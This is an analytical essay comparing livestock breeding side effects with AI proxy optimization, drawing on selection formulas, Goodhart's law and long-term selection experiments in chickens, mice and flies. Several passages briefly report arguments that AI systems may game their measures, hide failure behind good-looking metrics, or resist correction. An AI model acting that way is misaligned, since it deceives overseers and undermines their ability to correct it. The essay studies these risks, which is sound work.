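# Livestock breeding side effects as evidence about strong optimization of proxies

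## Animal breeding and the argument about optimizing a proxy

Livestock breeders choose which farm animals become parents so that later generations better serve some human purpose. For about seventy years they have used statistics and very strong selection, mostly on a few traits that are cheap to measure and earn farmers money, such as growth, milk and egg number. Those traits have improved enormously, but traits that nobody selected for have often deteriorated. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, blame this on breeding goals that centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare. They list lameness, udder infections and early culling among the problems.

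Like breeders, AI developers must choose what to measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they want, and a well-known argument in AI safety is that optimizing a powerful system hard on a proxy produces hidden side effects. Much of the support for this argument is theoretical. Breeders have optimized complicated living things hard for decades and kept records, though people dispute how well breeding compares to AI development. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, favors this comparison over the more common one with natural selection because breeders and AI developers both choose what to reward.

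### How a breeding programme works

A breeding programme repeats the same cycle each generation. According to Oldenbroek and Calus (2024) in *Textbook Animal Breeding and Genetics*, breeders first define a breeding goal, the full set of traits they say they want to improve. They then record the animals' weights, yields, pedigrees and, these days, DNA. From these records they estimate each animal's breeding value, the part of its merit for a trait that it passes on to offspring. A bull's breeding value for milk, for example, can be estimated from his daughters' yields. Breeders combine these values into a selection index, a weighted score used to rank the animals, and mate the highest-ranked ones. The improved stock then spreads to ordinary farms. Before the next round, breeders check how much progress they have made and how much genetic diversity they have kept, according to the chapter *Key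 issues in basics of animal breeding* (2024).

The proxy is the selection index. It can include only traits that somebody has recorded and given a weight, even if the breeding goal mentions robust, long-lived animals.

How fast a trait responds to selection depends first on its heritability (h²), the share of the variation between animals that comes from inherited gene effects that add up from gene to gene, called additive effects. The worked examples in *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* (Putz, 2025) give a heritability of 0.40 for body weight in broilers (meat chickens) and 0.22 for a score for sound legs, so a bird's own weight is a better guide to what its chicks will inherit than its own leg score is. A trait's heritability does not depend on its importance. *Heritability and Repeatability*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of litter size in pigs, which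 may have a low heritability and yet be worth a great deal of money. Selection on animals' own records therefore changes highly heritable, easily recorded traits fastest, whether or not those traits matter most.

Selecting on one trait can also change others. The genetic correlation between two traits is how closely their inherited values go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. If it is negative for milk yield and fertility, a breeder who selects only for milk yield will lower fertility. Geneticists call this a correlated response, which is a change in an unselected trait caused by selection on another. Here, a side effect means an unwanted correlated response, or harm from inbreeding, that follows selection.

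For the selected trait itself, the standard prediction is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection* uses the example of a herd that averages 80 litres of milk. The farmer breeds from cows that average 120, so S is 40 litres. If heritability is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 40 = 12 litres, and the daughters average 92 litres, compared with their mothers' 120. This assumes the bulls are as superior as the cows; if the bulls were picked at random, the gain would be 6 litres. Walsh and Lynch explain in *Short-term Changes in the Mean* that the daughters fall short because an animal's performance is an imperfect indicator of its breeding value, and parents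 with exceptional records owe part of them to things they cannot pass on.

Breeders usually restate the equation so that it gives progress per year:

R = i × r × σ / L

Here i is the selection intensity, the selection differential in standard deviations of the trait. Breeding from the best half of the animals gives an intensity of 0.80, from the best 5% 2.06, and from the best 1% 2.67. The accuracy r is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values, and σ is the standard deviation of the true breeding values. L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when the offspring that replace them are born. In Putz's two illustrative cases, broilers with the top 5% as parents and an interval of one year gain 180 grams of body weight a year, while beef calves with the top 10% as parents and an interval of five years gain 2.8 kilograms of weaning weight a year. The calves would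 gain five times as much if their interval were also one year. Much of the effect of genomic selection, which means choosing parents by breeding values predicted from thousands of DNA markers, comes from shortening L.

The equation works well for one trait over one generation. Walsh and Lynch caution that the response after many generations is much less predictable, because selection changes the gene frequencies on which the prediction depends. So a breeder can know fairly precisely what the next generation will weigh but have only a rough idea what the twentieth will be like.

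### The argument as four claims

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the worry about proxies in a form that Neth (2026) quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. Spelled out, the argument needs four claims, and each could be true without the others:

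1. People want many things and measure few of them.
2. Strong optimization of the few lowers the rest.
3. People notice the losses late.
4. The losses are hard to undo.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the claim that optimizing only some of what people want makes the rest decline. It models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher. Under a further condition on what is feasible and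 what people value, the person's loss can be made arbitrarily large by setting the minimum low enough.

Neth accepts the first result but objects to what people conclude from it. In one example, people want the largest sum of two goods, x and y, but 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A machine that maximizes only x ends with about 4.25 of x and no y. People who started with 3 of each lose, because their total falls from 6 to 4.25. People who started with 2 of each gain slightly, even though the machine has eliminated y and missed the best possible total of about 6.6. So a decline in everything unmeasured does not by itself show harm. Neth's own condition for eventual harm is that some unmeasured good is above its minimum today, and that losing it entirely would leave people worse off than now, whatever else they gained.

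A dairy herd easily meets that condition, since no amount of milk makes up for cows that cannot conceive. But breeding can never reach that end point, because infertile cows leave no calves, and Walsh and Lynch note that natural selection of this kind can work against a breeder well before then. Neth also concedes that his results concern the long run and imply nothing about speed. Breeding can test what happens before the end point, including whether unselected traits decline under realistic selection and whether that decline outweighs the gains in the selected traits. A decline in unselected traits does not by itself show a net loss, though the two are easily confused.

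On late notice, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), pictured systems trained to produce outcomes that look acceptable to people on video. By the time things have gone badly wrong, he wrote, "those videos still look fine". The measure goes on reporting success because success on the measure is what the training produced. (Christiano's median expectation, in the same discussion, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

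*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the strongest form of the claim that losses are hard to undo. It argues that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, and that going past that point with a capable general system risks an irreversible loss of control. The irreversibility depends on the extra premise that capable agents will act to keep themselves running and resist correction, which chickens do not do. If a side effect of breeding proves hard to reverse, the cause will be genetic, financial or institutional, and the case will support only a weaker form of the claim.

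### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

Goodhart's law describes how a measure fails under optimization pressure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Strathern's later generalization, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, and breeding provides more examples of some than of others.

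The regressional mechanism is the simplest. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. The 120-litre cows with 92-litre daughters are an exact example. Breeders have understood this for most of a century and correct for it whenever they estimate a breeding value. The effect is also fairly harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, the law holds only very weakly. If the gap instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, extreme gaps are common, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. Most production traits in livestock are polygenic (influenced by many genes of small effect), and their distributions tend to be close to normal. Noise of this sort should slow a breeder's progress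 somewhat without doing damage.

Extremal effects arise when selection pushes a population into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Pig litters may be an example. The number of piglets born is a reasonable proxy for the number of healthy piglets while litters are moderate, but *Research in Reproduction* reports that selection for high fecundity has led to more illness among fetuses and more runts. However, a constant negative genetic correlation between litter size and piglet health would lead to the same result without any change in the relationship at the extreme.

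The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene in the system and break the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that selection alone cannot do this, and they count evolutionary selection over generations as selection, so breeding by itself is not an example. But farmers also intervene, above all through feed. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* raises the possibility that selecting animals in nutrient-rich surroundings led people to overlook limits on how much energy an animal can take in and process. If so, the case resembles one that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which someone sets a shared cause of the measure and the goal to its maximum. An animal may need a sound constitution to produce much when feed is short, so high yield is weaker evidence of soundness when feed is unlimited. This explanation is a hypothesis about livestock and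 has not been established.

The adversarial mechanism has no real counterpart in the animals. Bloom and Nesov write in *Goodhart's Law* that optimizing a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to correlate their own goal with it. The closest livestock example is a finding, cited in *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, that hens from lines selected for egg production were more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens. Such a hen may do well at her neighbours' expense, but she doesn't know that anyone is counting eggs and has no goal involving the count. This difference matters because much of the alarm about advanced AI concerns systems that might understand how people score them.

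Some of the best-known side effects fit none of the four mechanisms well. Cows selected for milk do give more milk, but they are relatively infertile. *Research in Reproduction* links this to an energy deficit around the time the embryo implants, while allowing that other factors may play a part. Breeders left fertility out of their selection criteria and it fell, with no need for noise or a change of regime. This is much closer to the unmentioned attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes a grave view of the risks, states that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the real target.

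### Four questions about the evidence

How much a piece of breeding evidence counts for or against the argument depends on four questions. One is whether anyone foresaw the harm. *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), a chapter of Oldenbroek and Calus's textbook, describes harmful correlated responses as difficult to predict. Where breeders did predict a harmful response and went ahead anyway, the harm came from their incentives, and better forecasting would not have prevented it.

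Another is the detection lag, the time from the start of intensive selection to general recognition that it causes a given harm. According to the same chapter, the lag exists because people need time to see that a problem is structural and spreading rather than a coincidence. Husbandry compensation can lengthen the lag, because changes in feeding, housing, medicine or handling can offset a genetic decline and so hide it. Comparison with a control line, a population kept without selection, can reveal the hidden decline if someone kept one.

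In the breeding cycle described in *Introduction to animal breeding*, the textbook's opening chapter, every round is supposed to end with a critical review that may change the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that updating the proxy in a similar way can prevent harm to the principal in their model. Neth replies that their method requires measuring the things people left out because they could not measure them. Breeding records can show how often a missing trait could not be measured, and how often breeders could have measured it but would have had to pay to record it.

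Results from livestock breeding may not transfer to AI training, because the two processes work differently. Breeders choose once per generation among whole animals, whose genes have been shuffled by chance. Gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI, repeatedly makes small changes to all of a network's weights in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Harm from inbreeding has no obvious counterpart in gradient descent, but harm from leaving something out of the objective might. Finding out whether it does requires evidence from trained models as well as livestock.

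## What theory predicts about traits left out of the objective

Geneticists can use the correlation between a selected trait and an unselected one to calculate how much the unselected trait should change. AI researchers have a more abstract theory, in which everything left out of an objective eventually declines. The two theories overlap less than one might expect.

### The formula for a correlated response

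When breeders select on trait X, the expected change per generation in another trait Y is

CR = i × hX × hY × rG × sY

Here i is the selection intensity on X, hX and hY are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y, rG is the genetic correlation between them, and sY is the phenotypic standard deviation of Y, which is the standard deviation observed in the animals. The University of New England's lecture slides *Genetic Correlation* derive the formula from the slope that relates breeding values for Y to breeding values for X. The product i × hX is the chosen parents' superiority in breeding value for X, in genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by rG gives their expected superiority or inferiority in Y, and multiplying by hY × sY converts the result into Y's units of measurement.

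Suppose dairy breeders select the best fifth of their animals on milk alone, which gives an intensity of 1.4. Let the heritability be 0.35 for milk and 0.04 for fertility, with a genetic correlation of -0.3. These values are realistic. *Genetic Relationships Among Resilience, Fertility and Milk Production Traits* estimates a heritability of 0.35 for milk yield in African crossbred cows, and *Genome-wide association mapping for dominance effects in female fertility* puts the heritability of fertility traits generally below 0.05. Refsdal (2007), in *Reproductive performance of Norwegian cattle from 1985 to 2005*, cites an average unfavourable correlation near 0.3 between fertility and production. The formula then gives

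CR = 1.4 × 0.59 × 0.20 × (-0.3) × sY ≈ -0.05 sY

Fertility falls by 0.05 standard deviations a generation while milk rises by 0.49, about ten times as fast. A researcher would need records on roughly 6,300 cows from each of two generations to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a drop. National databases are much larger, but feeding, housing and insemination practice change over the same years and can shift fertility by more than the genes do. After ten generations, or fifty years at five years a generation, the loss is about half a standard deviation if the terms in the formula stay the same. About 69% of the original cows would have been more fertile than the average descendant.

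### What changes when fertility enters the index

Adding fertility to the selection index stops its decline only if it is given enough weight. If breeders knew every breeding value exactly and measured each in genetic standard deviations, fertility would hold steady when its weight was 0.3 times the weight on milk. With a smaller weight, fertility would still fall, but more slowly than if it were left out of the index.

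Holding fertility steady in this ideal case reduces progress in milk by about 5%. The reduction is much larger when breeders have poor information. If they have one record of each trait per animal, and the environment does not itself link the two traits, it is about 31%. If they have the averages of 100 daughters per bull, it is about 9%.

The difference comes from how accurately breeders can predict an animal's breeding value. For a trait with a heritability of 0.10, an animal's own record predicts its breeding value with an accuracy of 0.32, while the average of 100 offspring gives an accuracy of 0.85 (Van der Werf 2005, *Genetic change of multiple traits*). For fertility in the example, the accuracy of an own record is only 0.20. Protecting a weakly inherited trait is therefore much easier for breeders who already keep extensive records. Van der Werf adds that when traits are unfavourably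 correlated, the best balance between them depends much more on the economic weights people choose.

Dairy breeding in Israel is a real case close to the example. Breeders there added conception to the national index in 2000. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, measured conception as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs. They estimated a heritability of 0.05 and a genetic correlation of -0.38 with protein yield. Their figures imply that the average breeding value for conception fell by about 1.1 percentage points between 1981 and 2000. It rose by 2.9 points between 2000 and 2018, while breeding values for fat and protein yield also kept rising.

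The cows' actual conception rates did not follow their breeding values. The average fell from 55.6% for cows born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018, so something other than breeding values was lowering fertility. Anyone looking only at the raw rates would have concluded that the correction had failed.

### Why traits are correlated

*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) describes two genetic causes of correlation between traits. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. The other is linkage, in which genes for different traits lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together. The reshuffling of chromosomes slowly separates linked genes, so a correlation due to linkage can fade over the generations. A correlation due to pleiotropy lasts as long as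 the gene still varies in the population.

Mice selected for body weight show how one cause can have several effects. Roberts, in *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, reports that such mice often grow fat as they age, even when they were selected for early growth, before they had put on much fat. Roberts suggests that this happens because rapid early growth requires a mouse to eat a great deal, and its appetite does not shrink to match when its lean growth slows.

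Another explanation for these side effects is that an animal's bodily resources are limited. Rauw and colleagues draw on a 1977 theory by Goddard and Beilharz, in which reproductive success is the product of its components, while the resources used by each component add up. If an animal has ten units to divide between the number of its litters and their size, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 and an uneven one gives 8 × 2 = 16. Natural selection should favour something near the even split, and a breeder who selects on one component pushes the animal away from it. Rauw and colleagues infer that traits outside the breeding goal will be the first to lose resources.

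Under this theory, the correlation between two traits also depends on the supply of resources. Both traits can rise together when resources are plentiful, but they compete when resources are scarce. This would fit what happens to high-producing Western dairy breeds in the tropics, which cannot reach their potential yield while staying healthy and fertile when they face heat, disease and poor feed. The theory is plausible, but Rauw and colleagues wanted more research on its quantitative side. Without numbers for how animals divide their resources, breeders cannot use it to predict which trait will suffer next or by how much.

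### What the formula cannot foresee

To use the formula, breeders need a value for rG, which they estimate from records of both traits in many related animals. If nobody records a trait, they can't use the formula to predict how it will change. Rauw and colleagues warn that even when records exist, estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ between populations.

Missing records can hide a correlation. Rauw and colleagues describe a pig study in which growth and leanness showed no clear genetic relationship with how soon sows bred again when the analysis included only sows that did breed again. When the researchers also counted sows that had left the herd after weaning a normal litter, assuming these had failed to come into heat, the relationships became consistently unfavourable. Weller and colleagues see a similar problem in dairy records, because farmers are more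 likely to cull low-yielding cows before their fertility records are complete.

Good management can also hide a genetic correlation. The observed correlation between two traits has a genetic part and an environmental part. In the dairy example, the genetic part contributes only about -0.04. If well-managed cows did slightly better on both traits, an environmental correlation of about 0.045 would cancel it. Rauw and colleagues cite a review that found little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970, but more frequent unfavourable associations in data from after 1975. These were observed correlations, so they don't show whether the genetic correlation had changed or had been there all along.

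The formula can also miss thresholds, because it assumes that each step of selection has the same effect as the last. Selection for body weight made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the hens and could no longer mate naturally. A forecast of steadily rising weight would not have shown at what weight mating would fail. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. The formula also leaves out an animal's effects on its pen mates, which the geneticist Bruce Griffing's theory of social effects includes.

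Selection can also change the correlations between traits. Douglas Falconer, a quantitative geneticist, argued in 1960 that selecting on several traits at once should make their correlations more negative. Gene variants that improve both traits soon spread through the whole population, so the remaining variation comes from variants that help one trait and harm the other. Weller and colleagues looked for this change in about thirty years of Israeli data and did not find it. The correlation between protein yield and conception stayed between -0.37 and -0.38. But Israel adopted genomic selection only in 2015, near the end of their data, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of much faster selection.

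### The model of proxy optimization

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes conflict, so they don't need to estimate correlations. In their model, increasing any attribute makes the person better off but uses up some of a limited capacity, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The machine may take any route through the feasible states, provided its score eventually reaches its maximum.

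In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value the sum of four things: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, so the best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls.

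The early rise occurs because the system moves capacity from plentiful attributes to scarce ones, where a little more is worth a lot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of capacity an attribute's sensitivity. Sensitivity typically falls as the attribute increases, so continuing the same trade eventually does harm.

Their theorem about unlimited harm depends on a condition called compactness. The states that capacity permits and that the person rates at or above a chosen level must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds capacity or makes things worse than that level. The theorem is that this condition holds for every level if and only if any incomplete objective can push the person below any level, however bad, when the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

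Neth thinks the condition is too weak because real floors may be high enough to prevent any loss. In his example, people who start with two of each good end up slightly better off. He also thinks it is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. When he puts the total from the same example through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, compactness fails, yet the machine still drives the omitted good to zero and misses the best outcome.

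Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Minimal Balance: in every best feasible state, some omitted attribute is above its floor. If this holds, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state. To accept the condition, people need to agree only on which states are best, without putting numbers on the rest. It seems a better foundation than compactness, though it establishes only that something better was possible. To show that maximizing the proxy makes things worse than they are today, Neth needs his stronger condition about losing an omitted good entirely.

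Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest remedies, one of which has a close counterpart in breeding. If the machine must keep every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. The index that held fertility steady does this for one trait, but it reduces progress in milk by between 5% and 31%. Breeders can also hold constant only the traits they record.

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective so that it targets whatever currently has the highest sensitivity. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth doubts that people could make the necessary measurements and suggests a more modest rule, which is to stop when things get worse overall. He concedes that this is hard when the harm is delayed, and the dairy example is such a case, with a loss of 0.05 standard deviations a generation.

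### Proxy failure in general

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers a looser account that covers governments, brains and evolution as well as AI. In this account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and residents bred rats in response. The agents need not understand the scheme, or even be conscious, since selection among passive agents can have the same effect. In a breeding programme, the breeder would be the regulator, the selection index the proxy and the animals the agents.

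A proxy comes under pressure to drift away from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. Livestock breeding meets both conditions. An animal's rank decides whether it leaves offspring, and a cow's body has many ways of producing more milk, some of which may use up reserves she needs to conceive. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to fail more often, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

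Proxies don't always fail under pressure. Some stay informative because they have a direct causal link to the goal, and competition or selection acting on the regulator can limit the drift. Something similar may have happened in Israel, where conception and length of productive life improved more between 2008 and 2016 than the index alone predicted. Weller and colleagues point out that natural selection also favours these traits and that farmers prefer bulls with high fertility, though they also give statistical reasons for the gap. The account by John and colleagues can help identify where a proxy might fail, but breeders need the genetic formula to predict which traits will decline and how fast.

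### Where genetics and the proxy model disagree

In genetics, the sign of the correlation determines whether selection raises or lowers the omitted trait. If the correlation in the dairy example had been +0.3, selecting on milk alone would have raised fertility by 0.05 standard deviations a generation. Real correlations can be positive or negative. ICBF (2015), Ireland's cattle breeding federation, explains that when a bull's daughters give a lot of milk, their protein yield is almost always high too, but the percentage of fat in their milk is often low. The sign can differ even between measures of fertility. In the African crossbreds, higher yield went with an earlier first calving, which farmers generally want, but also with longer gaps between later calvings, which they do not.

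Selecting on a proxy can improve a trait faster than selecting on the trait itself. The University of New England slides compare selecting on length with selecting on weight to breed heavier salmon. If length has a heritability of 0.16, weight has one of 0.09 and their genetic correlation is 0.95, selecting on length increases weight 27% faster. If the correlation is only 0.15, selecting on length increases weight 80% less than selecting on weight does.

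Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result has no such exceptions, since every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, even if it rose earlier. The main reason for the difference is that their machine can reach any combination of attributes that capacity permits, so it could keep a gain in milk yield while giving up fertility. A breeder has to choose among existing animals, and a gene that improves both traits brings both benefits.

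The theories also describe different periods. The genetic formula is reliable for the next few generations, and the proxy model describes the end of the process. Falconer's argument suggests that breeding might move from one to the other as selection uses up the variants that help both traits, leaving only those that help one and harm the other. Thirty years of Israeli records show no sign of this shift, but they show no plateau in the selected traits either, so that population may still be far from the end of the process.

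Genetics therefore supports the claim that strong optimization of a few traits makes some of the others decline and some improve, but not the broader claim that it lowers the rest. Side effects alone cannot settle which theory describes livestock better. Rauw and colleagues found the most striking ones in broilers, which have short generations and which breeders had selected very intensely for almost nothing but body weight. Both theories would predict this. Omitted traits that improved would be better evidence, and Rauw and colleagues think favourable responses probably exist. But their review set out to collect undesirable effects, so it cannot show what share of omitted traits got worse.

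## Long-term selection experiments: limits, costs and natural selection's resistance

Long-term selection experiments show more fairly than a review of known harms how often selection has side effects. Researchers select on one trait for decades in steady conditions and keep either an unselected control line or a line selected in the opposite direction. They can then compare the lines on any other trait, though they have measured some traits only late and others not at all.

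### Chickens selected for high and low weight

In 1957 researchers in Virginia crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens and started two new lines from the offspring. They bred one line for high body weight at eight weeks of age and the other for low body weight. Siegel and Honaker (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens*, report that the experiment has produced one generation a year since then, with the same hatching date and almost the same feed each year. After 67 generations the heavy line weighed more than ten times as much as the light line, and their weights did not overlap.

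Yang, Zan and colleagues (2020) report in *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* that the founding males averaged 878 grams. By generation 53, males averaged 1,712 grams in the heavy line and 134 grams in the light line. Appetite, immune responses, reproduction and metabolism had also changed, and Yang and colleagues describe a loss of overall fitness in both lines.

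The formula for a correlated response does not explain why both lines were harmed. If selecting for high weight lowers fertility, selecting for low weight should raise it. The founders may already have been close to the weight at which chickens survive and reproduce best, so any large change was harmful. Another possible explanation is that inbreeding, which is unavoidable in a small closed line, harmed both lines regardless of their weight.

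### Mice selected for weight

Early experiments on mice seemed to show that growth has a firm limit. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) reviewed lines in which selection for high weight stopped working at around 30 grams at six weeks of age, and selection for low weight at around 12 grams. The lines reached these limits after ten to thirty generations.

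A later experiment produced mice far heavier than 30 grams. In 1969 a research institute in Dummerstorf, Germany, began crossing eight strains of mice into one founding population, and it has kept an unselected control line from that population ever since. In 1975 it started a line, called DU6 or Titan, selected for the weight of males at six weeks. These males averaged 29.8 grams at the start, about where the earlier lines had stopped. Müller-Eigner, Sanz-Moreno and colleagues (2022) report in *Dietary intervention improves health metrics and life expectancy* that by generation 180 they averaged 90 grams, compared with 35 for the controls. The earlier limit therefore applied to particular populations, not to mice in general.

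Selection greatly reduced fertility in the DU6 line. Langhammer, Wytrwat and colleagues (2021), in *Two mouse lines selected for large litter size display different lifetime fecundities*, found that 63% of DU6 pairings produced a litter, compared with 96% in the control line. Over a lifetime, DU6 females averaged 1.9 litters and 18 pups, and control females 5.8 litters and 62 pups. Yet first litters were almost the same size, averaging 10.4 pups in the DU6 line and 11.5 in the control line, so researchers who measured only the size of first litters would have seen very little of the damage.

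In the review of side effects in laboratory animals, Roberts attributed the poor reproduction of large mice mainly to their fatness and thought that inbreeding might contribute. The Dummerstorf mice fit this explanation fairly well. The institute also bred a line for body protein, which produced large but lean mice. In that line, 86% of pairings produced a litter and females had 3.3 litters in a lifetime. These mice reproduced better than the large, fat ones but worse than the controls. Roberts recommended restricting the feed of selected animals because separating the effects by breeding would be difficult and inefficient.

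The harm to health took much longer to establish. Renne, Langhammer and colleagues (2013), in *Lifelong Obesity in a Polygenic Mouse Model*, found up to five times as much fat around the testes of DU6 males as in controls. But the mice controlled their blood sugar better as they aged, and the researchers proposed them as a model of harmless obesity. Müller-Eigner and colleagues then followed the mice until they died. Half of the DU6 males had died by 325 days, compared with 645 days for the controls, and five of the six DU6 hearts examined at around 25 weeks contained scar tissue. Changing the animals' diet lengthened their lives and reversed some of the metabolic damage.

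The institute kept a control line throughout, but the report of halved lifespans came 47 years after selection began. A control line can reveal a side effect only if researchers measure the affected trait at an age when the effect is present.

### Mice selected for large litters

The Dummerstorf institute also bred two lines for large litters, FL1 and FL2, both started from the same founders in the 1970s. It selected both lines on a score that combined the number of pups with the weight of the whole litter. Each female had only one litter, and the score was based on that litter. After more than 170 generations, Langhammer and colleagues found an average of 20.6 pups in FL1 first litters and 21.4 in FL2, nearly double the control line's 11.5. Individual pups were no lighter than control pups, probably because the score included litter weight.

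When the researchers let females go on breeding, FL1 females had 86 pups in a lifetime, compared with 62 in the control line. FL2 females had only 53, because they stopped breeding much earlier. Ludwig, Bohleber and colleagues (2026) report in *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription* that FL2 mice also have lifespans about 20% shorter than those of controls. Ludwig and colleagues report a normal lifespan for FL1 mice, while Langhammer and colleagues report a longer one.

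Selection on the same proxy, from the same founders and in the same place, raised lifetime output in one line and lowered it in the other. The two lines probably kept different genes by chance. From the founders' genetic correlations, breeders could have predicted only the average outcome for such lines, and they could not have told from the first litters which line's lifetime output would fall.

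Even FL1's success depends partly on how the researchers kept the mice. In the lifetime experiment, they reduced every litter to ten pups at birth, and few of those died. In earlier generations, when mothers reared their whole litters, 28% of FL1 pups and 43% of FL2 pups died before weaning. Hygiene was also poorer in those years, so litter size may not explain all the deaths.

### Why gains stop

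The textbook explanation for a plateau is that selection has used up the useful variation. Once every animal carries the same variants of the genes that affect the trait, the best animals have no genetic advantage to pass on. Gains can also stop while plenty of variation remains, if extreme animals leave fewer offspring. Natural selection then opposes the breeders' selection, and the trait stops changing when the two cancel out.

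Researchers can tell these causes apart by relaxing selection, which means breeding from animals at random, or by reversing it. A line that has run out of variation will stay where it is either way. If natural selection was holding the line back, the average should drift back when selection is relaxed and move quickly when it is reversed. Roberts tried both on mice that had reached their limits. The large line did not respond to either. The small line drifted back slightly when selection was relaxed and responded readily when it was reversed. In a later summary, Roberts (1967) wrote that the large line had effectively exhausted its variation, while the small line had kept a surprising amount. Roberts thought the most likely reason the small line had stopped shrinking was that the smallest mice more often died before the age at which the researchers chose parents.

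Lerner and Dempster (1951), in *Attenuation of Genetic Progress Under Continued Selection in Poultry*, studied chickens that researchers in California had selected for long shanks (the lower part of the leg). The selected line's lead over an unselected flock grew from 0.30 centimetres in 1939 to 1.32 in 1944, but was 1.25 in 1949. Heritability had not fallen, so a lack of genetic variation could not explain why progress had stopped.

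Lerner and Dempster calculated how far the chosen mothers' average shank length exceeded that of their generation. They did this twice, first counting each mother once, then counting her once for every daughter that survived to be measured. Suppose one hen's shanks are 1.0 centimetre longer than average and she has one such daughter, while another's are 0.2 centimetres longer and she has three. The hens' simple average is 0.6 centimetres above the generation's, but their average weighted by daughters is only 0.4 above. A third of the intended selection is lost because the hen with the longer shanks left fewer daughters.

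In the real flock this loss was 6% up to 1945 and 23% in the last six years. Most of it came from eggs that failed to hatch. Lerner and Dempster estimated that the loss could cancel nearly half of the early rate of gain. They suspected that non-additive gene effects accounted for much of the rest, but they could not test this or rule out that natural selection explained the whole plateau.

The same researchers found no such loss in a flock selected for egg number. Gains had halved, from 6 eggs a year to about 3, but the best layers left slightly more daughters than the others. This is unsurprising, since laying eggs is part of reproducing.

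Abplanalp (1962), in *Modification of selection limits for egg number*, suspected that the trouble in this flock came from what the egg counts measured. A hen might lay well only because nothing had gone wrong for her, so selection would favour birds of untested hardiness. Abplanalp therefore starved every hen for 24 hours at regular intervals and selected those that still laid the most. After five or six generations, hens from these lines laid about 94 eggs by 40 weeks of age under this treatment, compared with 76 for hens from the old lines. They also laid about 20 more when fed normally, although their eggs were somewhat smaller. The flock had evidently kept useful variation that ordinary egg records did not reveal.

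Feed can also cause a plateau. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* describes quail whose growth stopped improving after about 25 generations and began improving again when they were fed a better diet.

### What happens when selection is relaxed

The clearest case of natural selection undoing artificial selection is a fruit fly experiment that Lerner and Dempster recount. Mather and Harrison selected flies for a high number of abdominal bristles. The number rose for 20 generations, but fertility fell so far that the line nearly died out. After they stopped selecting, bristle number returned to near its original level within about five generations.

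They then selected for bristles again, starting from flies of the relaxed line. This time the number of bristles rose without any loss of fertility, and it stayed high after selection stopped. Mather attributed the difference to linkage. He thought that by the second attempt, some genes for more bristles had separated from neighbouring genes that reduced fertility. If he was right, the loss of fertility in the first attempt was not a necessary consequence of having more bristles.

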